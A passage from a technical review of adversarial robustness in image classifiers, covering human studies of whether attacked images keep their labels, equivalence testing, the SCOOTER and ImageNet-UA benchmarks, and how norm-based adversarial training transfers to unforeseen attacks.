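| NatADiff | none | two | 65.3% and 66.8% |
| Latent search | 720 | four | 90.4% |
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | up to 100 | two | 95.9% and 97.7% |

These defences are older than the networks that lead RobustBench today, which train on much stronger attacks. The first, second and fourth rows use the same four Inception-family models, all from papers published in 2018. Three of them had ensemble training on FGSM images. The other two rows use a pair of models of similar age.

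The old models resist even norm-bounded attacks poorly. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, images that PI-FGSM made against an ordinary Inception-v3 fooled the four models 51.5 percent of the time on average, almost exactly DiffAttack's rate. By contrast, when Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with images made against an undefended copy, its error rate rose by at most two percentage points. The Adversarial Scenario Attack fooled the two defended models in its tests more often than any of the six ordinary ones.

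## How can one tell that an altered image still deserves its label?

An attack that goes outside the norm ball, such as the Adversarial Scenario Attack, may change an image's correct label, in which case the classifier's new answer may be right. Evaluators therefore need evidence that the original label still applies. This evidence usually comes from people, and papers differ in what they ask them.

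### Three standards of validity

Some studies check whether people give the altered image the same label as the original. Others check whether the image looks realistic, and others whether people can tell that it was edited. An image can meet one of these standards and fail another. A photograph of a dog tinted bright green keeps its label but looks unrealistic and obviously edited. If an attacker replaces the dog with a real photograph of a cat, the result looks realistic and unedited, but the label "dog" is wrong.

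A classifier makes an error only when its prediction differs from the image's correct label. The realism of the image and the invisibility of the alteration matter when a person might see the picture and stop the attack, but neither establishes the correct label.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) had five annotators judge whether two images show the "same item". This is a narrower test than whether the images share a label, because pictures of two different dogs would share a label without showing the same item. The annotators had to reject badly distorted shapes but accept added or missing accessories.

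### Why a realism score near 50 percent is weak evidence

In the AdvGAN and stAdv studies, people judged whether an original image or its altered version looked more realistic. People can choose the altered image about half the time even when they can tell the two apart, as they would with the swapped photograph of a cat.

People can also notice an edit without finding either picture less realistic. If an attacker repaints a red car blue, everyone may see the difference and still split evenly on which picture looks more realistic. An average can also hide large differences between images, since some may look clearly fake while others look better than their originals. Careless answers pull the score towards 50 percent. If attentive workers would choose the altered image 40 percent of the time, but half of all workers click at random, the score will be 45 percent.

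Small studies make this worse because they can miss a slight preference for the original images. The stAdv study by Xiao and colleagues was just large enough to detect one. With a quarter as many answers, its margin of error would have doubled. The range would then have included 50 percent, the value for no preference, and the attack would have looked more successful.

### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups do not differ and checks whether the data contradict this. If they don't, the groups may be the same, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

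An equivalence test reverses the assumption. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tries to reject two hypotheses:

$$\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}} < -\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}} > \Delta.$$

Here each $\mu$ is a group's average rating. The researcher may call the groups equivalent only after rejecting both hypotheses. At the usual 5 percent significance level, this requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the averages to lie wholly between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. A small or noisy study produces a wide interval and fails this test, so the attacker no longer benefits from weak data.

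The same reasoning works for the pairwise scores if the answers were independent. The 90 percent interval is roughly 45.4 to 48.6 percent for stAdv and 45.7 to 53.1 percent for AdvGAN. Both attacks pass with a margin of five points around 50, even though stAdv's score differs significantly from 50, but both fail with a margin of three points. AdvGAN fails despite its score of 49.4 percent because 500 answers are too few to rule out a difference of more than three points. Researchers therefore need to choose the margin before they see the data.

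### Six attacks and 346 raters

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, applied equivalence testing to unrestricted attacks. Under their definition, people must give the altered image its original label, and their average rating of how modified it looks must be within $\Delta$ of the rating for real images. The definition leaves out images made from scratch, which have no original. The experiments measured only the ratings, not the labels people gave.

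All 346 participants had passed checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention. The comprehension check required them to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues made those edits by hand to avoid training people to spot any particular attack. Each participant then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Edits are harder to spot when images appear singly than when they appear side by side.

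The six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet within an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Three change colours. SemanticAdv shifts an image's hue and saturation but keeps its brightness, cAdv recolours regions with a colourisation model, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region using colours typical of real scenes. The other three use generative models. DiffAttack and ACA alter the latents of a diffusion model. AdvPP samples from a generative model that favours images close in meaning to the original, and steers the samples towards a wrong label.

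| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, which used a margin of 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues chose that margin by simulating smaller samples from their first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The margin is therefore based on noise in the ratings and doesn't establish how large a gap would matter in practice. But the smallest gap was more than five times the margin, so all six attacks would have failed even with a margin of one point.

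Participants rated the real photographs lowest in the AdvPP and ACA experiments. They also took longer in those two experiments, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Fazlija and colleagues reasonably take both as signs that these attacks made people less sure of what was real.

They also conclude that an attack's success against the network does not correlate with how well it escapes notice. In their figures, however, the more successful attacks tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation about 0.7). Six attacks are too few to establish a trend, but a trade-off is plausible, since fooling a robust network should take larger changes. AdvPP's rating may also benefit from selection, because it succeeded on only about 240 of 2,966 photographs, and these may be the ones that needed the least alteration.

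Testing against a single, robust target limits the result. Most earlier work attacked undefended networks, which may take milder edits to fool. Fazlija and colleagues found that an attack's visibility did not predict how well its images transferred to four undefended networks, and they suggest that their findings are not specific to one target. The transfer result doesn't establish this, because the attacker had made those images to fool the robust ResNet. The participants were also looking for edits and had read a description of common ones, so somebody glancing at a picture would probably notice less.

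More importantly, nobody asked the participants what the images showed. In one published example, NCF adds red to a photograph labelled "green lizard". Viewers would surely still see a lizard, but the ratings don't measure whether they would still call it a green one. An attack can fail this test completely and still produce images that people label correctly, in which case the classifier's errors are real.

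### Automatic metrics and model judges

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so many papers use automatic measures of image quality instead. Fazlija and colleagues computed eight such measures, gave each attack points for its rank on each one, and added up the points. NCF, which people found the easiest to spot, came first with 31 points, while AdvPP, the hardest to spot, came fifth with 17.

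They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to rate every image on the same scale the human participants used. The next table orders the attacks from least to most obvious to people. An image counts as flagged if GPT-4o gave it a negative rating.

| Attack | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o | Flagged by GPT-4o | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29.5% | 1,865 |
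| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61.4% | 793 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89.1% | 1,329 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 88.7% | 696 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90.2% | 548 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 | 94.7% | 147 |

The Fréchet distance here uses the same calculation as FID but takes its features from a different network. Lower is again better, but its ranking is almost the exact reverse of the human ranking.

The reversal may be partly due to the number of images. Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small collections, and AdvPP had about 240 successful images, while NCF had over 2,700. Kernel distance, a related measure designed to avoid this bias, ranked AdvPP second and NCF third. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence against automatic metrics in general than it first appears, but it is a good reason not to compare Fréchet distances between attacks with very different success rates.

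Metrics that compare each altered image with its original avoid the problem of collection size, but they also agreed poorly with people's ratings. TOPIQ was the most consistent of 15 such metrics, yet its correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

GPT-4o did better. It gave positive ratings to 95.8 percent of real photographs and flagged about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. It flagged fewer than a third of the AdvPP images and gave them an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people gave them −0.52. But GPT-4o's average for real photographs was 1.81, and the gap between that and its AdvPP average was as wide as people's. When attacks are ranked by this gap, the three least obvious ones fall in the same order for GPT-4o as for people. GPT-4o is therefore more useful for comparing attacks with a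 baseline of real images than for deciding whether a single picture is authentic. Rating all 2,966 images from an attack that always succeeded would cost about $4.90.

Newer models may be better judges. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026), which alters images to protect them from unauthorised use in training, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three human experts rate 60 image-text pairs. It reports the average over all six raters, so readers can't tell from that figure whether the models agreed with the experts.

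### Changing the label inside the norm ball

Norm-bounded attacks can fail the same standards. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether pictures of birds had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked at L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 8/255. Participants recognised most attacked images at 4/255 and over 80 percent at 8/255, but mostly missed changes of 1/255, so they were not answering "perturbed" every time.

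That rate is about twice the 39 percent that Laidlaw and colleagues measured at 8/255, but their participants saw each image for only a second and had to compare two. At either rate, people often notice changes that the standard budget allows. This would be a problem for an attacker who needs to stay hidden, but it doesn't affect robust accuracy as long as the labels stay correct.

Sometimes they don't. A perturbation may change what people see while the classifier keeps its old answer. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, calls the result an invariance-based adversarial example. If $o(x)$ is the label people give, then the altered image $x'$ satisfies

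$$f(x')=f(x), \qquad o(x')\neq o(x), \qquad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon.$$

An ordinary robustness test would count the classifier's answer on $x'$ as correct, because it still matches the original label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built such images from MNIST digits. For each test digit, their program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts that would not change the training image's label. It used the difference between the two images to alter the test digit within the chosen limit. The program did not use a classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

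Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new one. At the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3, the label changed for 21 percent of the automatic images and 26 percent of the handmade ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 percent. In a separate test with no limit on how much any one pixel could change, altering about 26 pixels was typically enough, and the label changed for 55 percent of images.

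Adversarial training made classifiers worse on these images. An undefended network predicted the new label for 33 percent of the images that people relabelled at 0.3, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. The 0.3 results come from a small number of images, but the same pattern appeared at 0.4, where the undefended network predicted the new label 51 percent of the time and the trained one 16 percent. Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping the original label throughout the ball, even where that label has become wrong.

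A certificate has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was proven to keep the correct answer on at least 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 percent. It agreed with people on 12 percent of the 50 handmade images. The proof is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees an answer that people would call wrong.

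A smaller epsilon would exclude some of these images, but it would also exclude more of the harmless changes, such as the shifted stroke in the first section. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a perfect distance measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label. An imperfect measure could still be a large improvement on L-infinity.

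Tramèr and colleagues also added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### Can people label images attacked at the standard budget?

MNIST's budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, and for years most researchers assumed that changes within the smaller limit would not alter an image's correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, after training a network with 73.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. AutoAttack fooled the network on the remaining 2,629 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three team members then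 labelled the originals.

People gave the official label to about 64 percent of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 gave it to 44 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39 percent of those, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

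If people labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately used how accuracy rises with network size and training data to estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited computation. They take the agreement as support for both estimates.

The attack caused only some of the human errors. The labellers averaged close to 89 percent accuracy on the original images, which means they disagreed with roughly 300 official labels. Their accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked versions. That leaves around 650 additional errors, or 6.5 percent of the full test set. This estimate is rough because there were only three labellers, all from the team that trained the network. But 6.5 percent is large compared with the differences between leading defences,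 which are often a point or less.

Whether an altered image keeps its label also depends on the network under attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and adversarially trained networks to perturb photographs, then showed each result to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected the answers. Perturbations of size 30 from a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 moved about 90 percent of answers away from the original category. In targeted tests, people chose the attacker's category 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing. Showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

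An L2 size of 30 is far outside the standard budgets. On images this large, changing every colour value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of only about 12. The experiment therefore does not show how often people mislabel images at the usual limits. It suggests that Bartoldson and colleagues found so many invalid images because the gradients of a robust network point towards changes that people also see as another class. If so, the share of invalid images may grow as defences improve.

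In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) gives two examples from his own defence. He showed a lecture audience an image of a house and one of the sea, both attacked within 8/255, with a short list of possible labels. Most people, like the model, labelled the house a road and the sea a mountain. Two chosen examples are not evidence of how common this is. Fort also found that an earlier attack on this defence had exceeded its own limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, so the changes added up to as much as 160/255. The attack's authors acknowledged the mistake.

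Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. A network is then no longer penalised for giving the same answer as people. But they examined only images that the network had got wrong, so the correction can only raise the score. The invariance attacks on MNIST show that a network can also receive credit for keeping a label that people would change, and AutoAttack does not search for such cases.

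## How well does norm-based adversarial training hold up against other changes?

Networks adversarially trained inside a norm ball have remained vulnerable to most of the other attacks described so far, but to very different degrees. stAdv images made against undefended networks fooled PGD-trained ones 28 to 50 percent of the time. The six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues ran on an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 succeeded 8 to 92 percent of the time. Testing with just one such attack can therefore make the training look nearly useless or quite effective.

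*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presented a fixed set of attacks. The 2023 revision turned the set into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, which scores a network by its average accuracy under eight attacks.

### Attacks the defender has not trained against

In ImageNet-UA, the attacker has white-box access to the network. The defender may train the network by any method, but not on the test attacks, and may not block the attacker's gradients. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this setup to online advertising, where advertisers alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation.

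Each attack is a function $A$ that turns an image $x$ and a list of adjustable numbers $\delta$, called latent variables, into an altered image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

The attacker runs PGD on $\delta$ instead of on the pixels. In the Wood attack, for example, $\delta$ distorts a pattern of concentric rings laid over the picture, and the attacker can change the pixels only by bending the rings. Robust accuracy keeps its usual meaning because $\delta$ has a hard limit.

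Kaufmann and colleagues found that searching with gradients lowered accuracy far more than random search. Average accuracy was 7.2 percent under the gradient search, compared with 74.1 percent when they tried 1,000 random settings per image. For rotations, which have only three parameters, gradient search was the less effective method.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|
| JPEG | the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store small patches of the image |
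| Elastic | a smoothed flow field that moves the pixels |
| Wood | the shape of rings laid over the image |
| Glitch | sideways shifts of the colour channels within horizontal bars, after greying the image |
| Kaleidoscope | the colours and borders of polygons laid over the image |
| Pixel | how far each block of pixels fades into its average colour |
| Snow | the brightness of individual snowflakes |
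| Gabor | the strength of patches of striped noise |

Elastic is based on stAdv. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version. The attacker chooses a rough flow field in which no displacement exceeds $\epsilon$ pixels horizontally or vertically, then replaces each displacement with a weighted average of those around it. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so the new displacements stay within the limit. The averaging also forces neighbouring pixels to move together, which stAdv only encourages with a penalty.

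The benchmark's score, UA2 (short for "unforeseen adversarial accuracy"), is the plain average over the eight attacks:

$$\text{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f).$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy of network $f$ under attack $A$ with limit $\epsilon_A$. Kaufmann and colleagues set three limits for each attack and mainly report results for the middle one. Because the attacks run separately, a network with a UA2 of 20 percent could still fail on every image if the attacker could choose among the eight attacks for each image.

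Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether the attacked images kept their labels by asking people to name the object, which the realism studies of AdvGAN and stAdv did not do. Four raters per image chose a class from a list or marked the image as too corrupted. The majority vote was correct for 95.4 percent of unaltered images and about 91 percent of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest for Glitch, at 80.2 percent, with 16 percent marked too corrupted.

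The instructions told raters that one of the listed labels was present and asked them to avoid the "corrupted" option, which may have raised these figures slightly. People might also do worse on images made against adversarially trained networks, since Gaziv and colleagues found that changing images using such networks' gradients can alter what people see. But no network in the benchmark comes close to 80 percent, so most of the measured errors must be real.

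### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

The next table gives accuracies for some of the networks Kaufmann and colleagues tested. The L-infinity column shows accuracy under PGD at 4/255. ConvNeXt is a family of recent convolutional networks, and ViT-base is a vision transformer.

| Network and training | No attack | L-infinity | UA2 | Elastic | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
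| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 17.9% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 11.9% | 39.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 26.3% | 52.6% |
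| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 42.6% | 14.3% |

Norm-based training helps the ResNet-50 against changes the training did not cover. UA2 rises from 1.6 percent to 10.0 percent with L-infinity training and to 13.9 percent with L2 training, although accuracy on unaltered photographs falls by 20 points or more. ConvNeXt also gains, and it loses less accuracy. An ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size as the one in the table had a UA2 of 9.7 percent and classified 83.8 percent of unaltered images correctly. L-infinity training more than doubled its UA2 and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points.

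The ResNet-50's gains were uneven. L-infinity training raised its accuracy from 0.1 to 15.6 percent under Snow and from 6.3 to 23.9 percent under Wood. Accuracy rose only from 0.0 to 0.7 percent under Kaleidoscope and from 0.9 to 1.2 percent under Gabor.

L2 training leads in UA2 in the table only because of the JPEG attack. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it as the stronger baseline because of its higher UA2, but over the other seven attacks the L2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2 percent and the L-infinity-trained one 10.4 percent. L2 training may help against the JPEG attack because changing one JPEG coefficient affects a whole patch of the image, some pixels much more than others, and an L2 limit allows such uneven changes. On CIFAR-10, with a very large set of generated training images, the two kinds of training did about equally well, at 51.2 percent for L2 and 51.5 percent for L-infinity.

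### Networks that never trained on attacked images

Some networks do well on UA2 despite having no robustness inside the norm ball. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0.0 percent accuracy under the L-infinity attack but a UA2 of 19.2 percent, almost twice that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. The L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt-base has a slightly higher average, 22.3 percent, because it is more accurate on JPEG, Snow and Wood, but ConvNeXt-V2-large is more accurate on the other five attacks without any adversarial training.

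Its lead is largest on Elastic, at 39.1 percent against 23.8 percent. Even CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training photograph onto another, protects a ResNet-50 against Elastic better than either kind of norm-based training does.

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table, but its figures need more caution. When Kaufmann and colleagues reran the L-infinity test with two of the attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3 to 0.0 percent, while the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9 to 33.8 percent. The PGD results already looked suspicious because a larger budget hardly helped the attack on DINOv2, which usually means the attack's search is failing. Quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered DINOv2's accuracy only from 16.7 to 14.4 percent, while the ResNet-50's fell from 46.8 to 23.9 percent.

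DINOv2's UA2 is probably too high as well, because all eight unforeseen attacks also use PGD. Its JPEG score of 14.3 percent also suggests this, since it is close to DINOv2's misleading PGD figure, while the other networks in the table without adversarial training score 0.0 to 0.2 percent on JPEG. If PGD fails on the same 14 percent or so of images in every attack, DINOv2's true UA2 could be as low as 14 percent, below both ConvNeXts. A stronger search for the eight attacks would settle this, but Kaufmann and colleagues report none.

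ConvNeXt-V2 is therefore the better evidence that a network can resist unforeseen attacks without being robust to norm-bounded ones. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero inside the norm ball, so its 39.1 percent accuracy on Elastic is less likely to come from the attack missing adversarial examples that exist.

### Architecture, data and training

The ConvNeXt family allows a fairly well-controlled comparison of size and pretraining. ConvNeXt-V2 adds a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels before it learns to classify. The table gives UA2 for networks without adversarial training.

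| Parameters | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| about 28 million | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 10.6% | 19.1% |

At each size, the second version is 4.7 to 8.5 points better. Pretraining and the new layer were introduced together, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the improvement. Larger networks also do better, up to a point. The largest version, ConvNeXt-V2-huge, has more than three times as many parameters as the biggest network in this table, but its UA2 was 17.7 percent.

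More labelled data barely raised UA2. The ConvNeXt-V2-large in the earlier table had also trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger set of labelled photographs. The extra training raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 85.8 to 87.3 percent, but its UA2 only from 19.1 to 19.2 percent.

In adversarial training, data seems to matter more. Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 37.3 percent for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The same architecture and budget reached 51.5 percent with a training set a thousand times larger, generated by a diffusion model. That 14-point gain is large, though some details of the training may also differ.

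The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. Among networks trained at 4/255, the ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 7.9 percent, ConvNeXt-base 22.3 percent and ViT-base 25.8 percent. But newer architectures are usually trained with newer recipes, so comparing such models measures the combined effect of both. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet models trained at this same budget. The ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule, while the ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin models trained for 300 passes through the data with stronger augmentation.

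Network size also appears to have a different effect once training includes attacks. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack, most of which the networks had not trained on. They trained four sizes of ResNet on attacks limited by LPIPS, the perceptual distance used in the stAdv studies. The two smaller networks generally did better than the two larger ones, both on unaltered images and on average across the attacks. Dai and colleagues suggest that the larger networks overfit to the kind of attack they train on. Longer training helped against every kind of attack except Elastic, where it made the weakest results worse.

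### Does a higher norm score predict anything?

Kaufmann and colleagues found that among adversarially trained networks, those with higher norm robustness tended to have higher UA2. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, studied this on a larger scale, using 706 robust models and six unforeseen attacks. Two are norm-bounded, with a larger budget or a different norm. The others are stAdv, a recolouring attack called ReColor, and two attacks limited by LPIPS.

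For each unforeseen attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line across models to predict robustness to that attack from robustness to the attack used in training. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. $R^2$ was above 0.7 for the norm-bounded attacks but close to zero for stAdv on CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity. L-infinity robustness was a good predictor of robustness to only one non-norm attack, ReColor.

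The difference between the two studies may come from what they average. UA2 includes JPEG, which behaves much like a norm-bounded attack, and networks without adversarial training score close to zero on it. A few such attacks are enough to make the average rise and fall with the norm score, even if resistance to moving pixels does not.

A model with higher L-infinity robust accuracy can do worse against other attacks. Among the CIFAR-10 models in the paper, the one with the highest L-infinity robust accuracy, 70.7 percent, averaged 35.8 percent over the six unforeseen attacks. A model from 2020, ranked seventieth on the leaderboard with an L-infinity robust accuracy of 53.8 percent, averaged 46.2 percent over the same six. The 2020 model's training method therefore seems to matter more than its L-infinity score. The unforeseen attacks are less thorough than AutoAttack, though, and given the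 DINOv2 result, it would be worth checking whether the 2020 model scored higher only because the attacks missed adversarial examples.

Li and colleagues also extended the fitted line and estimated that a model with perfect L-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 would average only 52 percent over the six unforeseen attacks. Extrapolating from 70 to 100 percent is shaky, and the average includes attacks for which the line fits badly. Still, the estimate suggests that improving the norm score further would be a slow way to gain robustness to other changes. For example, increasing model size greatly improved L-infinity robustness but did much less for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

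### Why protection carries over to some changes and not others

Any attack that uses gradients depends on how fast the network's loss changes with the pixels. The attacker's gradient is a product of two parts,

$$\nabla_\delta L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x L,$$

where $J$ records how each latent variable changes each pixel, and $\nabla_x L$ records how each pixel changes the loss. Norm-based training makes the second part smaller near the training images, because a network with a steep loss would be easy to fool within the ball. A smaller $\nabla_x L$ slows down every attacker, whether the latent variables control snowflakes or displacements. The protection weakens once the attack has moved the image far from the region that training covered.

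This would explain a pattern in the results of Kaufmann and colleagues, who also ran the eight attacks with the snow, rings and displacements set at random rather than optimised.

| ResNet-50 training | Random settings | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| L-infinity at 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| L2 at 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The adversarially trained networks do worse than the ordinary network on random snow and rings, and better only when an attacker optimises the changes. Norm-based training thus seems to make a network's errors harder for an attacker to find without making the network better at recognising objects through snow. A defender who expects bad weather and no attacker would do better with ordinary augmentation. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, raised the score to 59.1 percent with random settings but only to 3.5 percent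 with optimised ones.

Resistance to one kind of change can also work against resistance to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple two-class task. Each input is a grid of numbers, with one strongly tied to the correct label and the rest only weakly. An attacker limited to small L-infinity changes can shift all the weak numbers slightly, and these shifts add up, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong number. An attacker who can slide the grid by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong number to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that resists this second attack has to ignore those positions and rely on the weak numbers elsewhere, so it cannot also resist the first.

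Engstrom and colleagues found this conflict on MNIST, where L-infinity training made a network much worse at handling shifts. The conflict should be milder on real photographs, which contain many strong cues. On ImageNet, the same kind of training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under the Elastic attack from 4.4 to 11.8 percent, so the general benefit outweighed any conflict with small, smooth displacements.

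Kang and colleagues studied the conflict by training against displacement as well as other changes. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on a hundred ImageNet classes, using L-infinity, L2, L1, JPEG and Elastic attacks at a range of sizes, and then tested each network against 32 attacks of the same five kinds.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because attack sizes have no common unit: nobody can say whether moving pixels by up to two positions is a larger change than altering colours by 8/255. If a test uses mild Elastic attacks and severe L-infinity attacks, robustness will appear to transfer well to Elastic and badly to L-infinity, whatever the networks have learned. Kang and colleagues therefore chose each attack's range of sizes so that training against the smallest barely affected ordinary accuracy, while the largest either defeated even networks trained against it or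 could confuse people. When they deliberately cut the ranges unevenly, Elastic and L1 looked stronger than in the full results.

Training on Elastic attacks with a limit of 4 pixels or more generally raised accuracy against Elastic attacks of that size and lowered it against every other kind of attack. The choice of units can't explain this result, because it compares networks under the same attack. Kang and colleagues warn that their search may have missed the worst Elastic displacements, so the gain against Elastic attacks might be smaller than measured.

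In the 2019 experiment, L2 training was also slightly worse than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks and better against all the others, including Elastic. In ImageNet-UA, the two ResNet-50s are almost equal on Elastic, at 11.9 and 11.8 percent, so the advantage of L2 over L-infinity is less general than the 2019 experiment suggested.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Elastic and stAdv were generally the hardest attacks for the 16 defended models. Dai and colleagues scored each model by dividing its accuracy by that of a small network trained directly on the same attack, then averaging over 20 attack strengths. The best model scored 38 percent on Elastic and 50 percent on stAdv. The best Elastic score came from a network trained only against L-infinity changes, so on that attack norm-based training did no worse than the more elaborate defences, most of which target several kinds of attack.

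### CLIP and other pretrained encoders

Many current systems use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. CLIP, one of the best known, was trained to match hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions, and it supplies the vision part of many vision-language models. Researchers usually make these encoders robust by fine-tuning them on attacked images, which takes far less computation than adversarial training from scratch.

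Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP encoders still relies heavily on norm balls. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares CLIP with several adversarially trained encoders inside vision-language models, at L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tests encoders against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model when added to many different images. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders resisted L-infinity patterns but were not robust in general, probably because they had been trained only on L-infinity changes. According to the paper, nobody had yet explored training CLIP against several kinds of perturbation.

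*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP and DINO encoders at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and uses them to judge which images look alike. Fine-tuning made their judgements agree better with people's, even on unaltered images. The paper then attacks the encoders within an L2 ball of radius 3, as a stand-in for threat models unseen in training. Li and colleagues' results suggest that L2 is a poor stand-in, because L-infinity robustness predicts robustness to other norms well but barely predicts robustness to stAdv, so an encoder could pass the L2 test and still fail when an attacker moves the pixels.

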